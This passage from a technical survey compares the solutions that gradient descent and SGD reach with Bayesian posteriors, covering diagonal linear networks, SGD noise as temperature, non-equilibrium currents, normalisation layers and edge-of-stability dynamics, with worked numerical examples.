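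For several examples, Woodworth and colleagues prove that if gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, it is the one that minimises

Q(β) = α² Σ q(β_i/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q(z) is about z²/4. For large |z|, it grows like |z| log |z|, which gives the L1 norm as α goes to zero.

For input (1, 2) and target 2, the two extremes are (0.4, 0.8) and (0, 1). The table gives the gradient-flow solution for four starting scales, next to the perfect fit whose u and v are closest to their starting values.

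| Starting scale α | Gradient flow ends at | Perfect fit nearest to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | (0.383, 0.809) |
| 0.5 | (0.342, 0.829) | (0.279, 0.860) |
| 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | (0.028, 0.986) |
| 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | (0.0003, 0.9998) |

In ordinary linear regression the two columns would be identical. Woodworth and colleagues show that here they have the same limits but differ at intermediate values of α. As α shrinks, the nearest fit approaches the L1 solution much faster than gradient flow does, and in some problems gradient flow needs an exponentially small α to get close to it.

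The choice of α can decide whether the network generalises. If the true β has only r nonzero entries out of d, the L1 solution needs roughly r log d examples to recover it, while the L2 solution needs a number proportional to d. However, a small α slows training, because u = v = 0 is a saddle point of the loss and training takes longer to leave its neighbourhood. Even when the true β is sparse, success also depends on the data matrix. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), which also covers deeper diagonal networks, shows a bias towards sparse solutions on the condition that the data matrix has the null space property. This roughly means that a change to β that leaves every training output the same must not be concentrated on a few entries.

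### What SGD noise does to the same network

The products u_i v_i are constant only for infinitesimal steps. If a batch holds one example, with input x and error r, an SGD step multiplies u_i by 1 − ηrx_i and v_i by 1 + ηrx_i. This multiplies their product by 1 − (ηrx_i)², which slightly shrinks the effective starting scale whenever r and x_i are nonzero. Full-batch steps also shrink it, but by less, because errors on different examples partly cancel in the average gradient.

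Pesme and colleagues analyse a continuous-time model of SGD and prove that, with high probability, it converges to a perfect fit that minimises the same function Q. The starting scale α is replaced, for each i, by the smaller number

α exp(−2η c_i ∫ L dt)

where c_i is the average of x_i² over the training set and the integral adds up the loss (a quarter of the mean squared error, in their convention) over the whole of training. Adding up the shrinkage in the previous paragraph gives the same expression to leading order. A slow decline in the loss makes the integral larger and the effective start smaller, which is also why adding random errors to the labels strengthens the effect.

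The paper tests this on sparse regression with 40 examples, 100 inputs and 5 nonzero true weights. SGD reached a lower validation loss than full-batch gradient descent across the starting scales tested. In a more direct test, SGD started at α = 0.01, and full-batch gradient descent started at the effective scale calculated from SGD's recorded losses. The two runs converged to nearly the same point. The formula needs the losses from the whole run, so it is easier to use for explaining a result than for predicting one, although the paper also bounds the integral in advance.

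Pesme and colleagues' claim that SGD's solution always generalises better depends on the true β being sparse, as it is in their experiments. The theorem also assumes small steps and simplifies the gradient noise, dropping terms that matter when there are very few examples. With the single example (1, 2), for instance, real SGD has no gradient noise, because every batch is the whole training set.

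Step size can still affect the solution in the single example, but here it moves the solution away from sparsity. Starting at α = 1, the initial error is −2, so one step with η = 0.05 changes u to (1.1, 1.2) and v to (0.9, 0.8). The effective weights become (0.4, 0.8), which fit perfectly. Gradient flow from the same start ends at (0.394, 0.803), slightly closer to the sparse solution. The large step reduced the product of u and v to 0.99 in the first coordinate and 0.96 in the second, where the input is larger, so the second effective weight was penalised more. The push towards sparsity is clearer when all the inputs have similar average size, as in Pesme and colleagues' experiments.

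All four ways in which training could affect the solution occur in this model. The starting scale selects the penalty, the step size and gradient noise alter that scale, and the loss integral depends on the path. The effects of step size, gradient noise and path should fade when α is very large. Pesme and colleagues observe in experiments, but do not prove, that the loss integral then goes to zero, so that SGD and gradient descent agree.

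### What the posterior of the diagonal network would give

The posterior needs a prior, which the model's formula does not specify. We assume that each u_i and v_i is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s². Then β_i = (u_i − v_i)(u_i + v_i) is a product of two independent Gaussians. If one factor is fixed, β_i is Gaussian with variance proportional to the square of that factor. The prior on β_i is therefore a mixture of Gaussians with gamma-distributed variances. *Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting priors* (2026) lists this type of mixture as the variance-gamma distribution. The prior density has a sharp spike at zero, and its tails fall off roughly as exp(−|β_i|/2s²).

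If each input had two such pairs of weights and β_i were the sum of the two products, the variance would be exponentially distributed and β_i would have a Laplace prior, which has exactly the L1 norm in its exponent. *Hadamard Langevin dynamics for sampling the l1-prior* (2024) starts from the Laplace prior instead and samples the resulting posteriors by running Langevin dynamics on products of weights.

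For the example with input (1, 2) and target 2, the exponential tails dominate when s is small, and nearly all the posterior lies close to (0, 1), which is also the limit of gradient flow from a small initialisation. As s grows, the posterior spreads along the whole line of perfect fits and its mean approaches about (0.83, 0.58), which is neither of the two extremes. A Gaussian prior placed directly on β₁ and β₂ with equal variances would give a posterior mean of (0.4, 0.8), whatever the variance.

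The single most probable setting of u and v is different again. It is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. For a given effective weight β_i, u_i² + v_i² is smallest when one of u_i and v_i is zero, and it then equals |β_i|, so the total is the L1 norm of β. *Smoothing the Edges* (2023) uses this equivalence to turn ordinary weight decay into an L1 penalty. The most probable weights therefore give (0, 1) for every s, even when most of the posterior is far from that solution.

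A shared limit also does not mean that the distributions match. When s = 0.1 and gradient flow starts at random draws from the prior, as in the linear regression case, the median β₁ at the end of training is about 0.07, whereas the median size of β₁ in the posterior is about 0.01. As s shrinks, the median after training falls in proportion to s and the posterior median in proportion to s². Both distributions approach (0, 1), but the posterior underestimates, by a growing factor, how far from that point training typically ends.

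One could also centre a very narrow Gaussian prior on the actual starting weights. Its posterior would concentrate on the perfect fit nearest to those weights, which is shown in the right-hand column of the table. That prediction is good at α = 1, but at α = 0.1 it gives β₁ = 0.028 instead of 0.097.

In diagonal networks with more than two layers, the posterior mode and gradient flow minimise different penalties. With D layers, β_i = u_i^D − v_i^D, and the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior minimise the sum of |β_i|^(2/D). This penalty is the L1 norm at D = 2 and favours sparsity more strongly as D increases. Woodworth and colleagues prove that gradient flow from small initial weights minimises the L1 norm at every depth from two upwards.

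### Networks that learn features

Diagonal networks are solvable because their output is linear in the input. Recent theory also covers wide nonlinear networks whose hidden features adapt to the task. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) uses the 1/width output scaling of mean-field theory and takes the limits in two orders.

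In one, they keep weight decay and added noise at a fixed temperature, let training run forever, and only then make the network infinitely wide. The final distribution is the posterior, and its mean prediction for squared loss has the form

Φ(x, X) [Φ(X, X) + cI]⁻¹ y

where c is positive and depends on the temperature and weight decay. The kernel Φ compares the last hidden layer's activity on two inputs. Unlike K, it depends on the targets. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) describes the choice of such a kernel as a trade-off between fit and rarity, since random weights seldom produce a kernel far from K. It proves, for a similar scaling and squared loss, that the best kernel differs from K whenever the training targets are not all zero.

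In the other order, Lauditi and colleagues remove the noise first, then widen the network, and let training time go to infinity last. With weight decay, the result is again a kernel predictor, but with the tangent kernel at the end of training. A simpler calculation shows why. When training converges, the weight-decay term balances the loss gradient, so the weight vector w is a combination of the gradients ∇f(x_μ) at the training inputs. In networks where rescaling all the weights only rescales the output, f(x) is proportional to w·∇f(x), and therefore to a combination of tangent-kernel values. Without weight decay, this balance is absent, and Lauditi and colleagues show that the kernel formula fails to match the predictions of a network of width 5,000 trained on 300 images.

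The posterior and noiseless training therefore still have separate kernels when features can change, just as they did when the kernels were fixed. In the first order of limits, none of the four influences survives, because the weights have unlimited time to lose their dependence on their initial values. In the second, weight decay removes the initial function's direct contribution, but the starting point and path can still affect which balanced state the weights reach.

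*A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) likewise derives one set of equations for both the posterior and the long-run, or stationary, distribution of Langevin training. It notes that Langevin training would become plain SGD if the noise came from batches of data instead of an independent random source. Even for Langevin training, the theory describes only the stationary distribution. *Lecture notes* (2026), an introduction to this family of theories, points out that stationary distributions alone cannot explain how the order of training examples affects learning, as in curriculum learning, where a network sees easy examples before hard ones.

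*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) reports agreement between a Bayesian theory and networks trained by Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. The theory lets training time go to infinity before the noise goes to zero, whereas the networks were trained without added noise from the start, which reverses the order. The paper acknowledges that the two orders may give different answers if training gets stuck in a local minimum, and that the agreement relies on discarding the runs that got stuck. The comparison therefore leaves out the runs on which the posterior and training would disagree.

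## When the noise in SGD acts as a temperature, and when it does not

Langevin training samples a tempered posterior because its added noise is equally strong in every direction and at every setting of the weights. SGD's noise comes from the choice of batch, and its strength may vary with both direction and weights. Whether SGD also samples a tempered posterior depends on how much the noise varies.

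### SGD as a stochastic differential equation

Let C(w) be the covariance of the single-example gradients at w. For a batch of m examples, much smaller than the training set, the gradient noise has covariance close to C/m. If m is not too small, the central limit theorem makes the noise roughly Gaussian. Counting each step as an amount of time η, SGD approximately follows the stochastic differential equation

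dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(η/m) C(w)^(1/2) dB

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. *Nonreversible Gauge Fields in Fokker–Planck Dynamics* (2026) obtains an equation of this type by matching the mean and variance of a single SGD step, and describes it as a limit of small learning rates and many steps.

Now suppose that C = cI everywhere, where I is the identity matrix and c is a constant. The equation is then Langevin dynamics with temperature

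T = ηc/(2m)

and its stationary distribution is proportional to exp(−L/T). With a flat prior, this is a tempered posterior with β = 1/(nT). For example, η = 0.1, m = 10 and c = 1 give T = 0.005. The weights are then distributed as in an untempered posterior with 200 examples, however many examples the network was trained on. Adding weight decay, in the form of a term γ|w|²/2 in the loss, supplies a Gaussian prior with variance T/γ. Changing the batch size would therefore change the prior as well as the tempering.

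Even with uniform noise, a run may take too long to reach this distribution. The time to leave a valley typically grows exponentially with the barrier height divided by T. In the two-valley loss with b = 1, the escape time from valley A at T = 0.005 contains a factor of e²⁰⁰. When escape is this slow, the temperature describes how the weights fluctuate within a valley, but the share of runs in each valley still depends on where the runs started.

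### What the batch-size experiments test

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, propose that the noise from small batches drives the weights towards minima with high Bayesian evidence, or low free energy in this report's terms. They approximate the evidence of a minimum from its depth and its curvatures. They acknowledge that batch noise is not uniform, and rely on earlier experiments in which small batches led SGD away from sharp minima.

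Their measure of the noise is ηn/m when m is much smaller than n. The n appears because their cost is a sum over examples, not an average. With uniform noise, this measure is proportional to 1/β, so keeping it fixed also keeps the tempering fixed.

To test the idea, Smith and Le trained a network with one hidden layer of 800 units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, without regularisation. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, and the network could not train with batches smaller than about 10. The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude. In experiments with larger training sets, it was also proportional to the number of examples once there were more than about 20,000. The advantage of small batches over full-batch training shrank significantly when Smith and Le added L2 regularisation.

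The proportionality to the learning rate supports the stochastic differential equation, but it does not show that the noise acts as a temperature, because learning rate and batch size enter the equation only through η/m, whatever the form of C. *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium* (Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues, 2023) derives the same invariance for stationary states that are not in equilibrium. The proportionality to the number of examples is closer to a Bayesian prediction, since it corresponds to a fixed β. But it concerns the batch size that gives the best test accuracy, and a test of the posterior would have to examine the distribution of weights or functions.

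### The spread around one minimum

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, do look at the distribution of weights. They treat SGD with a constant learning rate as a sampler, and ask how to tune it so that its stationary distribution comes as close as possible to the posterior. Their analysis rests on four assumptions:

- The gradient noise is Gaussian.
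- Its covariance is constant near the minimum.
- The steps are small enough for the differential equation to apply.
- The weights stay where the loss is quadratic and curves upward in every direction.

Let H be the matrix of curvatures at a minimum at w = 0. One SGD step multiplies w by I − ηH and adds noise with covariance η²C/m. If the covariance S of the weights no longer changes, then

S = (I − ηH) S (I − ηH) + η²C/m

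Expanding the product, dividing by η and dropping the small term ηHSH leaves

HS + SH = (η/m) C

Suppose a loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in the other, so that H = diag(100, 1), with η = 0.1 and m = 10. For uniform noise with C = I, the equation gives variances of 0.00005 in the steep direction and 0.005 in the shallow one. These are inversely proportional to curvature, exactly as in a posterior with 200 examples. If instead C = H, the noise variance is 100 times larger in the steep direction, which cancels the effect of the stronger pull back to the minimum. S is then 0.005I, so the weights spread equally in both directions.

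No single temperature can describe this second case, because the variance matches that of a posterior with 2 examples in the steep direction and one with 200 in the shallow direction. Hennick and De Baerdemacker derive their local tempered posterior using one effective diffusion coefficient, so that posterior cannot represent this difference. The case is realistic because C and H are approximately equal at the best weights when the loss is minus the log probability and the model can represent the true distribution.

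The example also breaks the third assumption. With η = 0.1 and curvature 100, each SGD step would multiply the distance from the minimum by 9, so the run would diverge. The differential equation has no such limit on the step size. With η = 0.001, SGD is stable, and the equation gives a covariance of 0.00005 times the identity for C = H. Keeping the dropped term raises the variance in the steep direction to about 0.000053 and hardly affects the variance in the shallow direction, so the approximation is good again.

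Tuning the learning rate helps only a little. Under the four assumptions, the stationary distribution is closest to the posterior in relative entropy when η = 2md/(n tr C), where tr C is the sum of the diagonal entries of C. For C = H and 1,000 examples, this is about 0.0004. The variance is then about twice the posterior's in the steep direction and about one-fiftieth of it in the shallow one. Mandt and colleagues show that momentum changes the scale of the covariance but not its shape, so it doesn't fix the problem. Multiplying every gradient by H⁻¹ would fix it, giving S = (η/2m)H⁻¹, which equals the posterior covariance when η = 2m/n. But this requires knowing the curvature, which plain SGD doesn't use.

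Mandt and colleagues report that their assumptions held for the models they tested, and they used constant-rate SGD to tune the hyperparameters of a Bayesian multinomial regression. The fourth assumption fails for large neural networks when the parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly form a surface, because the loss has no curvature along that surface.

One can still assign a temperature to SGD in a looser sense. *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) defines an effective temperature through a fluctuation–dissipation relation, which compares a system's spontaneous fluctuations with its response to a small push. The paper uses this temperature only to measure the size of the noise and leaves open whether it is a temperature in the thermodynamic sense.

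### Noise that depends on the weights

The second assumption also fails once the weights move far enough. With squared loss, the gradient on one example is the error on that example times the gradient of the output. The noise therefore shrinks as the errors shrink, and it vanishes when the network fits every example exactly.

For a single weight, one can calculate the effect exactly within the differential equation. Write D(w) = ηC(w)/(2m) for the local strength of the noise, and p(w) for the density of runs at w. The net flow of runs past a point, called the probability current, is

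J = −L′(w) p(w) − d/dw [D(w) p(w)]

The first term is the downhill drift and the second is the spreading due to noise. On a line with no way out at either end, a stationary distribution must have J = 0 everywhere, since any flow would pile runs up at one end. Solving for p gives

p(w) ∝ (1/D(w)) exp(−∫ L′(w)/D(w) dw)

If D is constant, this is exp(−L/D), the ordinary result. If D varies, it has two effects. The factor 1/D makes runs collect where the noise is weak, even if the loss is the same everywhere. For instance, if two equally long stretches have the same loss but the noise variance is four times larger on one of them, SGD spends 20% of its time on the noisier one, whereas the posterior with a flat prior would be split equally. In the exponent, D acts as a temperature that varies with position, so a rise in the loss is a smaller obstacle where the noise is strong.

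In the two-valley loss, the best fit in valley A leaves a loss of 0.01, while valley B contains a perfect fit. Uniform noise with T = 0.01 would put 54% of the equilibrium distribution in A. If instead D(w) = L(w), the noise is the same at A's floor but zero at B's, and the density is proportional to 1/L². Near B's floor, the density grows as 1/(w − 1)⁴, whose integral is infinite, so the whole distribution concentrates at the perfect fit. A run that enters B loses its noise as it approaches the floor and never returns to A.

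With uniform noise, the time a run takes to escape A contains a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. With D = L, the noise grows as the run climbs, and the factor is only 1.01/0.01 = 101. SGD therefore ends in B, even though the equilibrium at the temperature of A's floor gives A slightly more probability. If D were a smaller multiple of L, runs would escape A more slowly but would still get trapped in B.

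With many weights, the noise can vanish along a whole surface of perfect fits. A run then stops wherever it first reaches that surface, so the stationary distribution isn't unique. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) derives a one-dimensional stationary density by assuming the process is ergodic, meaning that every run eventually visits all regions in the same proportions, wherever it starts. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, reports that ergodicity fails in diagonal linear networks when one keeps the full dependence of the noise on the weights.

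### Detailed balance and persistent currents

A distribution is stationary if as many runs enter each region as leave it. Equilibrium also requires detailed balance, which means that equally many runs go each way between any two regions. Without detailed balance, runs can keep flowing in loops while the distribution stays the same. These loops are possible only with two or more weights.

Tilted noise is enough to produce such loops. Suppose that the batch noise tends to push both weights in the same direction, and that the loss is steeper in w₁ than in w₂. A typical kick takes the run from the minimum towards (1, 1). The steeper direction recovers first, so the run moves towards (0, 1) and only then back to the minimum. A kick the other way leads through (0, −1). Both excursions go round anticlockwise, and from the equation for S, the average area swept out per step is

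(η²/2m) · C₁₂ · (h₁ − h₂)/(h₁ + h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the two curvatures and C₁₂ is the covariance of the gradients in the two directions. The area is zero if the curvatures are equal or the two components of the noise are uncorrelated. So there is no circulation in the earlier example with C = H. That example satisfies detailed balance, yet its distribution is not the posterior.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, describe both departures with an implicit potential Φ, defined so that SGD's stationary distribution is proportional to exp(−Φ/T), with T = η/(2m). Any stationary distribution has this form for some Φ, so T acts as a temperature for the loss only if Φ is the loss. Under assumptions that include a unique stationary distribution, they prove that Φ is the loss only if the noise is uniform. In the example with C = H, the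 loss is 50w₁² + w₂²/2, but Φ is w₁²/2 + w₂²/2. The part of the gradient that Φ does not account for drives the weights round closed loops.

They then measured the noise in small networks on MNIST and on the CIFAR image sets. The rank of the noise's covariance matrix was only 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights, which is strong evidence against uniform noise. The spectrum of the covariance hardly changed between 20% of the way through training and the end. The low rank also makes a unique stationary distribution doubtful, because noise that never acts in some directions cannot remove the influence of the starting weights in those directions.

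Their evidence for the loops themselves is weaker. They trained a small network for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data) and found slow, roughly periodic components in the weight changes and correlations over very long times. A slow drift along nearly flat directions could produce similar patterns. The full gradient was also still falling, by about a factor of three over the run, which suggests that training had not become stationary. Their most striking example, in which the weights circle a saddle point instead of settling in a minimum, uses a force with a built-in rotation. No loss has such a gradient, so the example illustrates a mechanism but does not show that SGD does this on a real loss.

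SGD can be checked for stationarity by comparing 2⟨w·∇L⟩ with η⟨|g|²⟩, where g is the batch gradient and the brackets are averages over time. The two must be equal once the average squared length of the weight vector has stopped changing. *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* (2019) derives relations of this kind that hold exactly in any stationary state. They hold with or without probability currents, so passing the check does not show that SGD is in equilibrium.

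Adhikari and colleagues measured the circulation. They trained a seven-weight network to fit 200 points on a curve, and a linear classifier with 490 weights on shrunken MNIST images. In simulations of 10 to 100 million steps, the spread of the weights and the area they swept out agreed closely with the theory. The runs also produced entropy, which here measures how much more probable a stretch of training is than the same stretch in reverse. It would average zero at equilibrium. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) similarly finds that, in ordinary linear regression, SGD follows a modified loss with circulating currents on most data sets.

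These results show that SGD can be stationary without being in equilibrium. Adhikari and colleagues studied fluctuations around one minimum in each network, so their work does not establish whether this affects which function a network learns. According to the review, some researchers argue that currents help SGD explore wide valleys.

Adhikari and colleagues also cite Feng and Tu's finding that the weights vary less in flat directions than in steep ones, which is the opposite of how they vary under the posterior. In the equation for S, this happens if the noise grows faster with curvature than it does when C = H. Adhikari and colleagues constructed a different stochastic training rule that has the same property but is in equilibrium on another loss landscape, so the property is not a sign of currents.

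### Shuffling, and forcing SGD into equilibrium

The analysis so far treats each batch as an independent draw, but most training code shuffles the data and uses every example once per epoch. The errors in the batch gradients would then cancel over an epoch if the gradients did not change as the weights moved. Because they do change, some noise remains, and its size depends on the curvature. In a direction of curvature h, if an epoch has k batches and ηkh is small, shuffling multiplies the variance of the weights at the ends of epochs by about (ηkh)²/12.

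In both of their networks, Adhikari and colleagues found that shuffling reduced the variances by about four orders of magnitude and moved the centre of the distribution slightly away from the minimum. In the example with C = H and curvatures 100 and 1, shuffled SGD with a small enough step size would have 10,000 times as much variance in the steep direction as in the shallow one, whereas the posterior's variance in the steep direction is one-hundredth of its variance in the shallow one. A temperature calculated from η/m alone would not account for any of these effects.

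Adding noise that is equally strong in every direction can push SGD towards equilibrium. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) computes gradients on batches and adds Gaussian noise with variance 2ηT at each step. The batch noise contributes η²C/m, so the added noise dominates only if η is much smaller than 2mT/C. To sample the untempered posterior with 1,000 examples, batches of 10 and a noise variance C of 100 in the steepest direction, η would have to be well below 0.0002, which would make sampling slow.

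*Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) notes that SGLD has some error at any fixed step size. *Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics* (2025) traces part of this error to batch noise that breaks detailed balance, and finds that the effect shrinks as batch size increases.

Two methods reach equilibrium by changing the noise. Adhikari and colleagues' SGWORLD combines SGLD with shuffling, which leaves so little batch noise that the added noise can dominate at larger learning rates. In a test problem with a known posterior, SGWORLD's error fell orders of magnitude faster than SGLD's as the learning rate decreased. In an earlier conference abstract, Hinczewski, Adhikari and colleagues proposed running a "thermalized" version of SGD after ordinary training has converged, to estimate the posterior distribution of a network's predictions.

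### Networks with normalisation layers

A recent defence of the thermodynamic picture concerns networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. In the extreme case, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the network's output unchanged, so the output depends only on the direction of the weight vector. The vector's length r still affects training. For a given direction, the gradient is proportional to 1/r, so a step turns the vector by an amount proportional to η/r², called the effective learning rate.

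Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Training Dynamics of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Explained by the Thermodynamics*, work out where r settles. The gradient is always perpendicular to the weight vector, so each noisy step makes the vector longer. Weight decay, with strength γ, makes it shorter. If the noise at length 1 has variance σ² in each of the d − 1 directions along the sphere, the two effects balance when

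r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1)/(2γ)

For uniform noise, the direction then has a stationary distribution proportional to exp(−L/T), with

T = √(ηγσ²/(2(d − 1)))

The batch size affects this temperature through σ². Quadrupling the learning rate doubles the temperature, and increasing the weight decay also raises it. Narrowing a Gaussian prior, by contrast, shortens the weight vector without changing the posterior over directions, because the output does not depend on the vector's length. In these networks, weight decay therefore controls the temperature and does not act as a prior over functions.

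If γ is treated as the pressure and r²/2 as the volume, the formulas reproduce the ideal gas law, pressure × volume = RT, with R = (d − 1)/2. Simulations of a three-dimensional toy loss with uniform noise closely matched the predicted distribution.

For a realistic test, Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained a narrow ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with 43,692 weights on CIFAR-10 for a million steps. They measured σ² and found that the length r followed the formula well, except at large learning rates and weight decays, where r was longer than predicted. In those cases, the vector is noticeably lengthened by the average gradient, which the differential equation leaves out of the balance.

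They also tested a prediction about entropy, which measures how widely the stationary distribution spreads. Multiplying η by a factor s and dividing γ by s should raise the entropy by (d − 1)/2 times log s. They estimated the entropy from the distances between 1,000 snapshots of the weights. This estimate is considerably biased, but they assumed the bias was the same for all settings. After smoothing, the relation held to within 2.5% for learning rates from 0.001 to 1 and weight decays from 0.001 to 0.1.

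Sadrtdinov and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for the thermodynamic account because the relation cannot be read directly off the differential equation. But the relation follows from scale invariance alone. If we multiply all the weights in a training run by √s, the learning rate by s and the weight decay by 1/s, the gradients become √s times smaller. With the larger learning rate, the gradient part of each step is then √s times larger, and the weight-decay part grows by the same factor. The new run is an exact copy of the old one, enlarged by √s. The weights' directions have the same distribution as before, and their greater length adds exactly the predicted entropy. This argument works for any kind of noise, in or out of equilibrium, so the close fit can't show that the noise acts as a temperature.

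Because the noise in real networks is not uniform, the theory uses Chaudhari and Soatto's potential Φ in place of the loss. Φ has no known formula here, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues could not test whether the stationary distribution minimises the resulting free energy. The theory also assumes that the total noise is the same in every direction of the weight vector, but the measured σ² changed with the learning rate and weight decay. As a result, the temperature didn't always rise with the learning rate. At a weight decay of 0.1, it fell as the learning rate went from 0.1 to about 3, then rose again. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest that a better comparison is a real gas, which deviates from the ideal gas law.

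They chose a narrow network partly because wider ones behaved differently. When a network had enough weights to fit the data and the learning rate was small, training converged to a minimum late in the run and never settled into a stationary distribution.

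## How step size and noise act near flat and singular minima

In a network with more weights than it needs, the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly usually form connected valleys, which can cross at singular points. The quadratic analysis of SGD near a single minimum can't determine where along a valley a run will end.

A model with two weights is enough to see what else matters. It multiplies its input by uv and has one training example, with input 1 and target 1, so that

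L = (uv − 1)²/2

When both weights are positive, the perfect fits form the curve uv = 1. They all compute the same function, f(x) = x, with different weights. At each point on the curve, the loss has curvature u² + v² in the direction perpendicular to the curve. The loss is flattest in this direction at (1, 1), where the curvature is 2. The curvature increases in both directions along the curve, reaching about 9.1 at (3, 1/3).

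### The curvature limit

Gradient descent with step size η cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η. In the two-weight model, let r = uv − 1 be the error. A step changes u to u − ηrv and v to v − ηru. Squaring both and subtracting shows that the step multiplies u² − v², the imbalance between the weights, by exactly 1 − η²r². Finite steps therefore reduce the imbalance for as long as there is an error, whereas gradient flow preserves it.

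With η = 0.25, the curvature limit is 8, so a run that starts at (3, 0.34) cannot settle nearby. Its error changes sign at every step and grows from 0.02 to about 0.86 in 17 steps. While the error is large, the imbalance falls, and the curvature falls with it. The error then decays, and the run ends near (2.56, 0.39), where the curvature is 6.7. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20, and a run from the same start ends almost exactly at (3, 1/3).

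The posterior cannot explain this difference, because it contains no step size. The stochastic differential equation for SGD cannot explain it either, because without noise it reduces to gradient flow, which would leave both runs near (3, 1/3).

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that real networks routinely reach this limit. They trained networks on the full training set at every step and measured the largest curvature of the loss, or sharpness. While the sharpness was below 2/η, training tended to raise it. In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units learned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. After the sharpness reached 200, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. Training didn't diverge,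 and the loss kept falling unevenly while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. In another run, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300, and the sharpness immediately started rising towards the new limit of 300.

Steps small enough to avoid the limit are rarely practical. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image classifier on CIFAR-10 with tiny steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so avoiding the limit would require η below about 0.0009. The rise is smaller in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With random batches, the sharpness doesn't level off at a fixed value, but larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharpness affects generalisation, and say they do not know whether sharp solutions differ in any important way from others. Their experiments establish an effect on the weights, but showing an effect on the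 learned function would need separate evidence.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why training survives the oscillations. Suppose the weights swing by x to either side of a central point, along the steepest direction. To first order, the effects of the two swings on the gradient cancel. To second order, the swings add x²/2 times the gradient of the sharpness to the average gradient. Descending the average gradient therefore lowers the sharpness, and larger swings lower it faster.

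The same paper averages out the oscillations and describes the remaining smooth path by a differential equation, the central flow. The central flow closely predicts the averaged path of real networks across many architectures, although its original derivation was informal. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives it more systematically and characterises it as gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is below 2/η. It notes that the usual limit of vanishing step size is useless here, because the sharpness would then never reach 2/η. *Edge Flow* (2026) also models the size of the oscillations, so unlike the central flow it reproduces how the sharpness first overshoots 2/η.

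Where a run stops depends on the loss function as well as on the stability limit, 2/η. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function on which gradient descent provably ends with sharpness just below 2/η, as it does on neural networks. They point out that matrix factorisation often leaves a wider gap below the limit, like the one between 6.7 and 8 above.

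### Drift along a valley under label noise

A run without noise stops moving once it has settled below the curvature limit, but noise in the labels can keep it moving. Suppose that at every step, a fresh random error with mean 0 and variance σ² shifts the target in the two-weight model. The gradient in any single step is then nonzero on the valley floor, even though the gradient of the average loss is zero there. Each step still multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²r², and r² now averages about σ². Because the errors never stop, the imbalance shrinks to zero and the run ends up close to (1, 1), the flattest perfect fit.

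The drift is slow. With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, a run near (3, 1/3) returns to the valley floor in a few dozen steps after a disturbance, but the imbalance takes about 40,000 steps to fall by a factor of e. By then the weights are near (1.9, 0.5). After 200,000 steps they are close to (1, 1).

The weights move back and forth across the valley, as they do at the edge of stability, which gives the average gradient a component towards lower curvature. Cohen, Damian and colleagues credit Blanc and colleagues (2019) with first using this kind of argument for SGD. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) and Li, Wang and Arora (2022) also describe the averaged path of SGD. These analyses apply only in limits such as a vanishing step size, and once the loss is near zero.

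A low-temperature posterior behaves differently on the same valley. At temperature T, its cross-section at a given point is approximately Gaussian with variance T/(u² + v²), so the mass per unit length of valley is proportional to

φ(u, v)/√(u² + v²)

where φ is the prior. The valley's length per unit change in log u happens to be √(u² + v²), which cancels the denominator. With a flat prior, the posterior is therefore spread evenly over log u. If the prior is flat for weights between 0 and 10, only 15% of the posterior lies where the curvature is below 2.5. A standard Gaussian prior raises this to 56%, because it favours small weights. Lowering the temperature makes the posterior narrower across the valley but doesn't change its spread along it, whereas SGD with label noise approaches the flattest point under either prior.

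The drift leaves the function unchanged in the two-weight model, but in the diagonal linear networks that Pesme and colleagues studied, the same kind of shrinkage changed which function SGD learned. The drift continues only while errors remain, so with clean labels it stops once the network fits every example.

### Collapse onto simpler subnetworks

When u and v are equal, the gradient from any batch changes them by the same amount, so they stay equal. Larger networks have many sets of weights that SGD can't leave. Two hidden units with identical incoming and outgoing weights get identical gradients and remain copies of each other. In a network without biases, a unit with max(0, ·) or tanh activation whose weights are all zero gets no gradient. In both cases, a smaller network could compute the same function. A random start almost never lies in such a set, but noise can pull SGD towards it,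 an effect known as stochastic collapse.

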